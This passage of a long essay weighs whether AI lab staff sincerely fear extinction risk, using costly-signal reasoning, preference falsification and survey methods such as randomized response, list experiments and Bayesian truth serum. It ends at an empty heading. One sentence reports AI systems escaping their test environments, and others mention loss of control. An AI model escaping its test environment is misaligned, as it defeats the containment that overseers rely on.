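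According to MRC Free Speech America, Sacks himself has said that Anthropic might be acting for ideological reasons and not to shut out competitors. He may have meant politics in general, but if he meant the belief that AI is extremely dangerous, he was conceding that the company is sincere about the danger.

Anthropic's IPO filing told investors that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Lawyers list all sorts of risks in such documents, but some of this one had already happened. Sacks responded to Coxon's thread by demanding that the offering be paused until the claims were investigated, and the Pentagon said it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic after a dispute over safeguards on military use.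 That dispute shows that caution can lose the company customers, though it wasn't about extinction.

Yet the warnings didn't deter investors. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's offering in November was the largest ever. Perhaps investors took the fear as proof of power, as ScheerPost's theory would have it, or perhaps they ignored it and looked at the revenue. Now that the shares trade, an economist could compare their movements on days when senior staff issue warnings with those on other days, after allowing for the market as a whole. Until somebody does this, it isn't clear whether employees with shares have a financial reason to exaggerate their fear, because warnings raise the price, or to keep quiet, because warnings lower it.

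The same uncertainty applies outside the labs. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of independent safety research, depends on two share listings for its next $40 billion a year. The critics have financial interests too. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* describes Sacks as a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune from technology companies, and Coxon told his Stanford audience that Sacks and Huang "only say things that benefit their stock price". Anyone who rejects Hubinger's view because he works for Anthropic should, to be consistent, reject Huang's too, so it is better to look at what people have given up.

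### How a sacrifice works as evidence

Economists call an act a costly signal when it involves a sacrifice that a sincere person would be more willing to make than an insincere one. Michael Spence helped develop the idea in 1973, when he argued that employers could infer something about a student's ability from a degree, even if the student had learned nothing useful, as long as able people found the degree easier to get.

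A warning can be stronger evidence of sincerity when posting it costs money, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 researchers sincerely fear extinction and another 1,000 only claim to. If posting a warning is free, 600 of the sincere researchers and 400 of the pretenders might do it. The likelihood ratio is 600 divided by 400, or 1.5, so a reader who began at even odds should become 60% confident that someone who posts is sincere. If posting the same warning costs half a million dollars, only 50 sincere researchers and 5 pretenders might do it, the pretenders perhaps hoping to recover the money some other way. The ratio is then 10, and the same reader should become 91% confident.

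People who sincerely fear catastrophe are more willing to give up money to speak out, because staying silent troubles them more and because money is worth less to someone who doubts there will be much time to spend it.

Sacrifice can be strong evidence of fear, but its absence is only very weak evidence against it. In the example, 950 of the 1,000 sincere researchers made no sacrifice, so a reader who began by thinking a researcher was 50% likely to be sincere should lower that only to about 49% after learning that the researcher made none.

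### Coxon's equity

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. Leaving then was a real sacrifice, but outsiders can't tell how large because the value of his grant is undisclosed.

*'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI after eight months with equity worth about $700,000 on paper. Coxon's terms may have been quite different. Technology companies often spread a grant evenly over four years, so a hypothetical $4 million grant would deliver $500,000 at six months. By leaving when he did, Coxon gave up that first instalment, whatever its size, as well as the later ones that anyone who resigns gives up.

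The money Coxon lost is better evidence of his fear than his decision not to wait two months, which fits sincere alarm and good publicity sense about equally well. He might have refused to wait because he thought the next few months mattered enormously, or because he wanted the largest possible audience and the news would have moved on by November. When Wired asked why his warning had drawn attention when so many others hadn't, he said it was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to recent incidents in which AI systems had escaped their test environments.

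Coxon also has equity in OpenAI, which complicates his remark to Axios. The remark is true of Anthropic. But if frightening people raises the value of AI companies, he could gain through his OpenAI stake, and if it lowers their value, he loses money on that stake as well as the Anthropic shares he gave up. His OpenAI stake is presumably substantial after more than two years at the company, which would make the Anthropic shares easier to give up. He could clear up much of this by publishing the size of the grant he lost and saying what he plans to do with the shares he kept.

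### Kokotajlo's choice in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo's case is a clearer test of whether conduct fits the stated fear. He worked on AI governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems grew more capable. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused to sign. He said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and the *New York Times* put its value at roughly $1.7 million.

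Kelsey Piper reported on the agreements in Vox that May. After an outcry, Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would change its paperwork. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise not to criticise it, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

The refusal cost him nothing in the end, but it was still a sacrifice because he expected a loss when he made the choice. In the same way, a person who runs into a burning house is brave even if the fire turns out to be small. It would not have been a sacrifice if he had known that OpenAI would back down, but nothing suggests he did.

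His case is stronger evidence of sincerity than Coxon's. He already owned the equity, its approximate value is public, and he could have kept all of it by signing a document and staying quiet. He gained almost nothing by refusing except the freedom to speak, whereas Coxon's resignation could also be explained by ordinary reasons for leaving a job.

Neither sacrifice shows what other people believe. There is no obvious reason to think Coxon would have been more likely to give up his shares if 60% of his colleagues shared his fear than if 10% did, and he might even have been more likely to leave if he felt alone. As direct evidence about his colleagues, the sacrifice therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. It helps indirectly by making it less likely that he invented the conversations he described, but he could still have heard from an unrepresentative set of people. The sacrifice is even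 weaker evidence of the danger itself, since people have given away their farms because they sincerely but wrongly expected the world to end on a particular date.

### Attention, standing and a cause

Resigning can bring a person publicity and new career options as well as money. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* noted that Coxon had a Wikipedia article the day after he spoke out. Interviews with Wired and Time followed. He talked about becoming an independent commentator on AI or working for an auditing agency, and Gizmodo thought it was obvious that he had more choices than the week before.

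The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes, according to paddo, who regards this as a normal press embargo. Such embargoes are normal, but this one shows that he planned the thread's release and expected attention.

The prospect of fame weakens the signal because it gives pretenders a reason to send it. If it raised the number of pretenders in the earlier example from 5 to 25, the ratio would fall from 10 to 2, and the reader's confidence from 91% to 67%. But Coxon could hardly have counted on this much fame. paddo compares the thread's 169 million views with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for an Anthropic researcher's in February 2026. Judging by those cases, Coxon could have expected a busy week and some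 invitations. Two months after he resigned, he told Grayson's newspaper that he still felt he was "shouting into the wind".

A more interesting suspicion is that Coxon was serving a cause. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) says that Coxon had ties to effective altruism before he trained a large language model. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour, and many of its members regard AI as the greatest threat to the long-term future. Goertzel, an AI developer who is dismissive of the movement's fears, mentions a 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London college of political technology, and a grant the following year from a foundation that funds such work. He puts the grant at about $20,000 but admits that the exact figure is gossip. He adds that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the movement,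 had long encouraged people to take jobs at AI labs and change them from within. Goertzel thinks Coxon already had his fears when he arrived and chose when to voice them.

If all of that is right, Coxon is more likely to be sincere, since he would have held the fear for years before it could bring him any attention. Goertzel himself says that the fear "seems heartfelt". But it weakens the impression that Coxon became frightened because of something he saw inside the labs. The public learns less about AI from someone who was already worried, spent three years in the industry and left still worried than it would from a sceptic who changed sides. Coxon may also have been more likely to notice colleagues who agreed with him.

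### "If they believed it, they would quit"

Critics raise a different objection about the people who stayed at the labs. They argue that nobody would keep working on something they thought had a real chance of killing their own children. Since most lab employees do keep working on it, and are very well paid, the critics conclude that these employees don't believe in the danger. Goedecke reports a blunter version, that anyone who really believed this would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter.

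The weak step is the first, which assumes that quitting would reduce the danger. Lab employees give two main reasons for thinking it wouldn't.

One explanation is the race between labs. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as convinced that no rival would act responsibly, and Goedecke explains why this can feel so urgent to insiders. Many researchers expect the first AI that can improve itself to pull away from all the others very quickly, and perhaps to stop anybody else from building one. A researcher who thinks a careless competitor will otherwise get there first may feel obliged to work harder *because* the technology is so dangerous. Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians that the attitude was "If we don't do it, somebody else will." He didn't admire it, and listed it alongside the wish to make a lot of money and, among a few people in the industry, the wish to see AI replace humanity.

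The other reason is the hope of lowering the risk from inside. A small change in the probability of extinction affects a very large number of people, so the arithmetic can be startling:

expected lives saved = 8 billion × (risk removed − risk added)

An alignment researcher who thinks her work cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million would expect it to save about 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. She could believe that she contributes less than any of her colleagues and still think it would be wrong to leave.

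Suppose her work also makes the models more reliable and so easier to sell, which brings in money for the next and more dangerous model. If this adds two in a million to the risk, her work leads on balance to 8,000 expected deaths. Nobody can measure a change of one in a million in the probability of something that has never happened, or distinguish it from a change of two in a million. Any estimate of whether she saves lives on balance therefore depends on guesses about how her employer and its rivals will behave. Her effect also depends on who would replace her. If that person would do nine-tenths as much good, her own contribution shrinks from 8,000 lives to 800, and if that person would do just as much harm, her leaving prevents none of it.

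When a calculation is this sensitive, a researcher with a large salary and unvested shares can easily find inputs that justify staying. That is a good reason to distrust her conclusion that her work helps, and it also means outsiders can learn little from her staying about whether she expects catastrophe. She may be fooling herself about whether her work helps and still be right that she is afraid.

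The hope of helping from inside is most natural for someone who works on safety. A pretraining researcher, whose job is to make models more capable, has a much harder time claiming that her work reduces risk, so she has to argue instead that her lab must keep up with careless rivals. But staff at every lab can see the other labs that way, so the argument gives all of them a reason to continue. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China at Anthropic, which helped to justify continuing. Krueger thinks it is a mistake to assume that nobody can stop the race from outside, because governments could restrict the supply of chips. An employee who accepts that might keep working while asking for rules that bind every lab, which is roughly what those who signed the July letter on pacing did.

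Frightened employees also have a selfish reason to stay, which the objection leaves out. Quitting wouldn't protect them. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 12% and resigns still faces practically the same risk, but has lost a salary. A frightened and entirely selfish employee would therefore stay, as would a frightened altruist who believed in the race or someone who wasn't frightened at all.

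People leave for many reasons, too. Ho left OpenAI because he thought the labs were wildly overvalued. If 6% of frightened researchers and 4% of unworried ones leave in a given year (these figures are also invented), a departure has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of fear. Staying has a ratio of 94 to 96, which is practically 1. A reader who began at even odds that an employee was frightened would end up at 60% if she left and just under 50% if she stayed. A departure is strong evidence only when the person makes a known sacrifice to leave and says why, as Kokotajlo did.

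Even Coxon doesn't treat working at a lab as a sign of indifference. When asked at Stanford what career advice he had for students, he said technically minded ones had about a year left to contribute at labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over the work of improving itself.

### Conduct that would reveal more

Choices that depend on what a person believes, such as how they save, would be better evidence. Money put away for 2050 loses about a tenth of its expected value if the saver sees a 10% chance of extinction before then, which is hardly enough to change anyone's pension plan. At 90%, it loses nearly all its value. Ordinary retirement saving is therefore compatible with Hubinger's "more than 10%", but would be hard to reconcile with the headlines about staff who *expect* the end within a few years. Private finances are hard to see from outside, and people save out of habit,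 so this would work better as a question in a confidential survey than as a subject for journalists.

Transfers within a company could also be evidence. A pretraining researcher who takes a pay cut to join the safety team has given up money for a belief while staying at the company, and personnel records would show whether such transfers are common. By contrast, Drake Thomas gives up nothing when he says that he would burn his equity for a slightly better chance of survival, because nobody can offer him that trade, though he may well mean it.

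Executives have more to give up. Coxon wants no more than 5% of AI computing power to go to training new models, and a lab that adopted anything close to that limit without waiting for its rivals would sacrifice an enormous amount. Sharma (2026) suggests a test that is more likely to happen. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, he advises investors to find out whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. Pausing a model that wasn't ready would prove little, and so would a delay in a quarter when sales were booming. If Anthropic held back a finished and profitable model on safety grounds in a bad quarter, that would be better evidence of what its executives believe than anything they have told reporters.

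## Why staff misstate their beliefs and how to get candid answers

Outsiders will seldom see an executive give up a quarter's revenue for safety, so most of the evidence about what lab staff believe will still come from what they say. Coxon's report assumes that executives choose their words for reporters and speak candidly among colleagues. They often do, but staff can also tailor what they say to colleagues, and a researcher may care much more about colleagues' opinions than a journalist's.

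### Pressure to sound calm, pressure to sound worried

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's views under social or career pressure. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, he defines a private preference as what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures". The public preference is what they convey to others, and falsification means choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. Strictly speaking, the term covers what people want. Kuran calls misrepresenting what one knows "knowledge falsification", but the pressures behind the two are much the same.

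Coxon used "privately" to mean away from the press, but Kuran means speaking with nobody to please, which hardly ever happens at work. What an executive says over lunch is therefore public by Kuran's definition.

Much of the pressure to sound calm comes from press offices. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind wrote in an online discussion that large companies tend to let staff talk to journalists only if they trust them not to say anything that could become a hostile headline, and that communications departments often insist on the right to edit podcasts. The researcher advised listeners to assume that anyone speaking for a large company is not fully speaking their mind. The researcher tried to say only true things in interviews but admitted that viewers of a recent one might draw some wrong conclusions. This is a firsthand account of something close to what Coxon described.

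Investors may add to the pressure. Fortune (2026) noted in August that Amodei had toned down his warnings about job losses and now called AI a multiplier of output. It also noted that Altman had changed his message in a similar way as both companies headed for share sales. Those warnings were about jobs, not extinction, and either man may simply have changed his mind.

At Anthropic, the pressure may run the other way. Every job candidate there has a culture interview, and one told Axios they were asked how they would feel if the company someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Another candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had answered honestly that this would not make them happy, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Some candidates for jobs at top AI companies pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching.

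An interview like this could affect Coxon's evidence in two ways. It may select people who really are worried, in which case the staff hold the belief he reported and hiring helps explain why. It may also teach people who aren't especially worried to sound as if they are. The question is only modest evidence of pressure to sound afraid, because it is about money and mission, and a candidate could answer it well while thinking extinction very unlikely. Still, an engineer at Anthropic who puts the risk at 2% might tell a reporter that the company takes safety seriously, and tell her team after a gloomy all-hands meeting that the risk scares her too. Neither remark reveals her estimate, and the private one is further from it.

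### How a whole group can misjudge itself

If enough people misstate their beliefs, even slightly, the result is pluralistic ignorance, in which most of a group misjudges what the rest believe. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published the best-known demonstration of it in 1993. They asked 132 Princeton undergraduates to rate, on a scale from 1 to 11, how comfortable they felt with students' drinking habits and how comfortable the average student felt. The students' ratings averaged about 5.3 for themselves and about 7 for the average student. Both numbers describe the same student body, so unless the sample was very odd, the students had misjudged one another. They saw classmates drinking cheerfully and didn't consider that those classmates might be hiding the same doubts.

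Prentice and Miller also followed students through a term. The men's attitudes moved towards the norm they had wrongly imagined, while the women's did not. A false impression of a group can therefore become a little more accurate as its members adjust to it.

Another explanation for the 1993 result is that students understated their own comfort to the researchers. In that case, their guesses about others might have been right. Comparing the two averages can't rule this out, so anyone who wants to measure pluralistic ignorance at a lab first needs a way to get candid answers about people's own views.

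Pluralistic ignorance might lead a relaxed majority at Anthropic to keep quiet because they hear alarm at meetings and assume everyone means it. At OpenAI, worried researchers might each mistake their colleagues' cheerfulness for a lack of concern. Coxon could therefore have described the two companies honestly but overestimated the worry at Anthropic and underestimated it at OpenAI.

Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what their peers think can change how they behave. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, randomly assigned groups of new Princeton students to discuss either how students misjudge each other's comfort with drinking or how to make responsible decisions. Four to six months later, students who had discussed the misjudgments reported drinking significantly less than the others. If a lab published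 its staff's real views, people there might then talk about the subject quite differently, so researchers should collect all the answers before anyone at the lab sees a result.

### What leaders already say in public

Readers can partly test Coxon's claim about softened language by looking at what leaders have said on the record. If leaders are already blunt in public, they aren't softening their language much.

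Axios' *Amodei on AI* reports that when Amodei was asked for his p(doom) on stage in Washington in September 2025, he said "I really hate that term", then answered 25%. He gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". His previous estimate was a range of 10% to 25%. Earlier that year, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he was optimistic but that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". According to Axios, he argued that people become more likely to rally against the risk as it rises. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano on the danger of losing control of AI.

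| Speaker | Risk stated in public | Outcome | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Elon Musk, xAI | As high as 20% | AI destroys humanity | None given |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | "Actually pretty high" | Doom, not further defined | None given |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI's board | "Meaningful risk" | "Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | "Very near term" |

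Amodei's figure leaves little room for a much higher private one, since he would have to be telling colleagues something like 50% for his terms to be plainly stronger. But Coxon accused executives of softening their phrasing, and Amodei's answer leaves some room for that. He was asked about the destruction of humanity and answered about things going badly, so he could, without contradicting himself, have told colleagues the same week that he gave extinction a 20% chance.

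Pichai's remark is compatible with a much wider range of private estimates, because "pretty high" could mean 5% or 40%. But Coxon never worked at Google, so he probably wasn't thinking of Pichai. The gap he described is most likely to exist among senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic who have never given a public figure.

In an interview broadcast on 13 September, Amodei said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). This supports Coxon in a general way, but Amodei had publicly put the risk at 25% a year earlier, so he was presumably accusing other people, including some who run competing companies.

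Public statements were also getting blunter by then. According to Axios, Altman and other OpenAI leaders were saying days before Coxon's thread that AI was entering a scary, uncontrollable phase. A fair test would therefore have to compare public and private remarks from the same few weeks. Otherwise, an executive whose fears had grown would look dishonest.

A small difference between the probabilities someone gives in public and in private wouldn't prove much either. Hinton, who has given a figure himself, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Someone who tells a reporter 10% and a friend 20% may be hiding nothing, since they might also give the same friend different answers on different days.

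### Feynman's slips of paper

Someone once found a gap between what an organisation's officials and its engineers believed, using only paper and a clear question. In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had urged NASA not to fly below 53°F. The temperature fell to 29°F the night before the launch, but the engineers' managers gave in and the launch went ahead.

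The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission investigating the Challenger accident, wondered whether engineers and managers disagreed about the shuttle's main engines, as they had about its boosters. He asked the Marshall Space Flight Center to let him meet some engineers without managers present. Managers came anyway and brought a 123-page presentation. After two hours, Feynman lost patience and asked directly whether the two groups disagreed. Lovingood, a manager, said of course not, because he had trained as an engineer himself.

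Feynman then asked everyone to write down the probability that a flight would fail because of the engines. The three engineers each wrote about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100% confident, then said 100% "minus epsilon", and finally put epsilon at 1 in 100,000. That was 500 times lower than the engineers' estimates, though minutes earlier he had denied that the two sides differed.

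Official estimates for the whole shuttle were just as far apart. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights before the program ended in 2011, so the engineers' estimate was much closer. There is no similar record for checking estimates of the risk from superintelligent AI.

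The method worked because Feynman asked people to put a number on a defined event and had them write it down before they heard anyone else's. He had learned nothing useful by asking directly whether there was a disagreement. An interviewer who asks an AI executive "Are you more worried than you let on?" will probably get the same kind of answer Lovingood first gave.

Engineers also disagreed among themselves, though people retelling the story tend to omit this. For the engines alone, Feynman reports failure estimates of 1 in 300 from engineers at Marshall, 1 in 10,000 from engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant. If he had polled only Rocketdyne, the gap between engineers and managers would have looked far smaller.

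Feynman found a gap between groups at NASA, whereas Coxon alleged a gap between what the same AI lab staff say in public and in private. Feynman suspected that NASA's managers didn't want to hear about the problems, so some of them may well have believed their own figure. The people at the top were the least worried at NASA, but Marks says they are the most worried at AI companies.

Feynman also had a presidential commission behind him, and the engineers answered candidly even with a manager in the room. A researcher surveying an AI lab couldn't count on either. Staff may fear for their jobs, or just for their standing with colleagues. Survey designers have spent decades developing ways to make it safe to answer honestly.

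### Randomised response

Stanley Warner published the oldest of these methods in 1965. The idea is to add chance to each answer, so that no single reply reveals much, and then remove the effect of chance from the total. At a lab it could go like this:

1. The survey shows two opposite statements. Statement A is "I put the chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2036 at 10% or more." Statement B is "I put it below 10%."
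2. Each respondent takes out a banknote and looks at the last digit of its serial number, without showing anyone.
3. If the digit is 0 to 6, the respondent answers "yes" or "no" to statement A. If it is 7, 8 or 9, the respondent answers statement B.
4. The researcher sees only the "yes" or "no", and never learns which statement it answered.

Call the share of staff who hold view A π, the probability of getting statement A *p*, and the share of "yes" answers λ. People who hold view A say "yes" when they get statement A, and everyone else says "yes" when they get statement B, so

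λ = π*p* + (1 − π)(1 − *p*)

and rearranging gives

π = (λ + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

With seven digits out of ten, *p* is 0.7. If 46% of answers are "yes", then π = (0.46 + 0.7 − 1) / (1.4 − 1) = 0.16 / 0.4, or 40%.

An employer who got hold of one person's answer would learn a little, but not enough to accuse anyone. The employer would start out thinking that person 40% likely to hold view A. A "yes" would raise that to 61%, and a "no" would lower it to 22%.

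This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. Matching that precision would take about 6,500 respondents, more than any lab has. Raising *p* to 0.9 would cut the margin to about 4 points, but anyone who answered "yes" would then be 86% likely to hold view A, which would give a nervous employee good reason to object.

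The method gives wrong estimates when people don't follow the instructions. Suppose one respondent in ten, whatever they believe, distrusts the method and always says "no". The share of "yes" answers falls from 46% to 41.4%, and the formula gives an estimate of 28.5% when the true figure is 40%. AI researchers may be better subjects than most, since many of them know differential privacy, a family of techniques for protecting data that uses the same idea.

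Warner's version suits a lab better than a popular later variant, in which dice tell some respondents to say "yes" regardless of what they think. The variant hides who says "yes" honestly, but only someone who doesn't hold the view would say "no". That is fine for a survey about tax fraud. At a lab, where admitting to a lack of fear might be awkward, it would expose the people who aren't afraid. Warner's version protects both answers by using two opposite statements.

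### List experiments

A list experiment needs no banknotes, and people find it easier to understand. The researcher randomly splits respondents into two groups. One group sees a short list of harmless statements, and each person says how many are true of them but not which ones. The other group does the same with that list plus the sensitive statement. Because the groups are otherwise alike, any difference between their average counts comes from the extra statement.

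James Kuklinski, Michael Cobb and Martin Gilens used the method in 1997 to study racial attitudes in the American South. They asked people how many things on a list made them angry, such as a rise in the petrol tax or million-dollar contracts for athletes. For half of them, the list also included a black family moving in next door. The researchers estimated from the difference between the groups that 42% of white Southerners were angry at the idea of a black family moving in next door.

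At a lab, the harmless items might be having a doctorate, having changed teams in the past year, cycling to work and having grown up abroad. If staff shown only these four items said that 2.1 applied to them on average, and staff also shown the extra item said 2.5, about 40% of staff would hold the view.

A list experiment is even less precise than randomised response. With 500 people in each group, and counts that typically differ from the average by about one, the margin of error is roughly 13 percentage points either way. The method would still show whether a view was rare or common, but it couldn't distinguish 35% from 45%.

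Someone for whom all five statements are true has to answer "five", which reveals that they are worried, and someone who answers "none" has denied being worried. Designers avoid this by choosing statements that are rarely all true or all false for the same person. The extra statement may also change how people treat the rest of the list, since most readers will take a line about human extinction next to one about cycling to work as the real point of the exercise. Colleagues also talk to each other, and one conversation would be enough for staff to discover that half of them had a fifth statement.

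Researchers can rarely check list experiments or randomised response against the truth, but a 2011 referendum in Mississippi let them do so. Voters rejected a proposal to define a fertilised egg as a legal person. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro later used several methods to ask voters how they had voted, and compared the answers with the official count. When asked directly, far fewer people admitted to voting against the proposal than really had. List experiments came closer to the count, and a form of randomised response came closest. However, no technique can recover a belief that someone didn't hold before being asked, and respondents may make up a p(doom) on the spot rather than remember it as they would a vote.

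### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec took a different approach in 2004. Where the other methods hide the answer, his Bayesian truth serum rewards people for giving an honest one, even when nobody can check it. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. The score has two parts:

score = log(*x*ₖ / *ȳ*ₖ) + α Σⱼ *x*ⱼ log(*y*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

Here *k* is the answer the respondent chose, and *x*ₖ is the share of all respondents who chose it. *ȳ*ₖ is the average share that people predicted for it (a geometric average, found by averaging the logarithms). The first part is positive when the answer is more common than people predicted. The second part sums over all possible answers *j*, and *y*ⱼ is the share the respondent predicted for each. This part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The positive number α sets how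 much prediction counts.

Suppose 40% of a lab's staff say they put the risk at 10% or more, when the average prediction for that share was 25%. Each of them scores log(0.40 / 0.25), or about 0.47. The average prediction for the other answer was 70%, but only 60% gave it, so they each score log(0.60 / 0.70), or about −0.15. Anyone who predicted that 10% would give the first answer and 90% the second would lose a further 0.31 if α is 1.

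This should reward honesty because, as Dawes pointed out, a person's own view is a sample of one. A worried researcher has herself as extra evidence that worry is common, so she should expect it to be more common than her unworried colleagues predict. She therefore sees "worried" as the answer most likely to turn out surprisingly common. An unworried researcher can reason the same way about "unworried". Neither knows in advance which answer will win, but each expects to do best by telling the truth.

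Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried this on psychologists in a 2012 study. They emailed nearly 6,000 academics at American universities and asked whether they had ever used any of ten questionable research practices, from leaving out inconvenient measurements to making up data. About 2,000 replied. Everyone could choose a charity to receive a donation, but the researchers told only some respondents that more truthful answers, as judged by Prelec's scoring, would increase the donation. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The incentive made little difference for a common practice such as not reporting every measurement, which most respondents admitted to anyway.

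The result fits the theory, since people would hide the worst behaviour most, but there was no official count to compare it with. Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz later objected that some of the questions were ambiguous and that answers to "have you ever" are a poor measure of how often people do something. Scoring the answers can't fix a vague question such as "Do you believe AI could kill us all?"

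Prelec's proof also depends on conditions that a lab might not meet. It needs many respondents who infer others' views from their own in roughly the same way and who expect each other to be honest. If staff agree beforehand to give the same answer, or if a rumour spreads about which answer is ahead, the incentive to answer honestly disappears. A few dollars for charity may also mean little to someone with millions in unvested shares. The method doesn't hide who gave which answer, so a survey using it would still need to be anonymous.

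### A survey that one lab could run

Anthropic has surveyed its own engineers and researchers about how they use AI and published the results. Staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work and felt 50% more productive. Someone outside the lab would need to run a survey about extinction, because few people would trust an employer to ask its staff whether its product might kill everyone.

A university survey centre could do it, with money from neither the lab nor anyone campaigning for or against it. The centre would keep the raw answers and publish the results whatever they were, and the lab would see them on the same day as everybody else. The lab would only have to supply a list of its research staff and half an hour of their time. Inviting all of them would be better than drawing a sample, since nobody would have to wonder why they had been picked. If the survey went out in early 2027,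 it could be this short:

1. What is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that AI causes human extinction by 31 December 2036?
2. What is the probability that by then people have permanently lost control of AI but humanity survives?
3. What percentage of research staff at this company do you think would answer 10% or more to question 1?
4. In the past year, have you made the risk sound smaller than you believe it is, larger, or neither? Please answer separately for people outside the company and for colleagues.
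5. Which band is your job in (junior, senior, or team lead and above), is your work mainly on safety, and have you been here less than six months, up to two years, or longer?

A random half of the staff would answer question 1 with a number. The others would use Warner's banknote method to say whether their number was at least 10%. If 25% of staff give a number that high when asked directly, but the banknote method yields an estimate of 45%, people are hiding their fear even in an anonymous survey. If the direct answers produce the higher figure, people are exaggerating it. Either result would be the first good evidence of whether staff feel pressure to understate or overstate their fear. With 900 replies, 450 to each version, a difference of less than about 12 points could easily be chance.

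A difference could also mean that people had misused the banknotes. The centre could check this by using the same method to ask staff whether they had worked at the company for more than two years, because the staff list already gives the true share.

The centre could test Marks's claim about seniority by comparing the median answer in each job band. It shouldn't publish figures for any group smaller than about 30, or colleagues could work out who said what. A lab may have only a dozen top executives, so they share a band with team leads. As a result, the survey can't show whether any particular executive says one thing to the press and another at work.

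Question 3 tests reports like Coxon's most directly. To detect pluralistic ignorance, Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance* recommends comparing a group's actual average attitude with the average its members perceive. Each answer to question 3 is, like Coxon's claim, an employee's impression of what colleagues believe, and the centre could compare it with what those colleagues said. It could do this separately for employees who, like Coxon, had been there less than six months and didn't work on safety. If their typical guess was 70% and the true figure was 30%, his impression of Anthropic deserves much less weight. If most of them guessed within ten points of the true figure, the next researcher who resigns and describes what colleagues believe is probably worth listening to on that subject, even at a lab that refuses to run a survey.

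## What surveys and open letters show

Nobody appears to have surveyed staff at a frontier lab about how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction. Researchers have asked other people, mostly academics, and at least one lab has surveyed its own staff on other questions. Lab staff do sign open letters, but the letters usually leave out how likely the signers think a catastrophe is.

### Researchers who publish papers

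AI Impacts, a small research group that studies how AI may develop, ran the most-cited surveys. In 2022 it wrote to 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. Each saw only some of the questions, and 149 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5%.

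Another 162 respondents, chosen at random, saw nearly the same question, except that it specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. Their median was 10%. The two results are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control can't be more probable than extinction caused by AI in any way. The groups were small, so chance may explain part of the gap, but people also tend to judge an event more likely when they are told how it would happen. The famous claim that "half of AI researchers" give extinction at least a 10% chance comes from the second result, where half the group was about 81 people.

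Katja Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with a wider range of conferences, and 2,778 researchers replied, about 15% of those invited. The median answer to the first version of the question was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

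Some lab staff must be among these respondents, because Google DeepMind's researchers often publish at such conferences. OpenAI's and Anthropic's researchers do so much less, and many engineers who build frontier models don't publish at all. AI Impacts gave no separate result for frontier labs, so its surveys can't show whether lab staff are more worried than other AI researchers. They do show that a 5% estimate is quite ordinary in the wider field, which fits Coxon's "could" but is below Hubinger's "more than 10%".

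### What a low response rate leaves open

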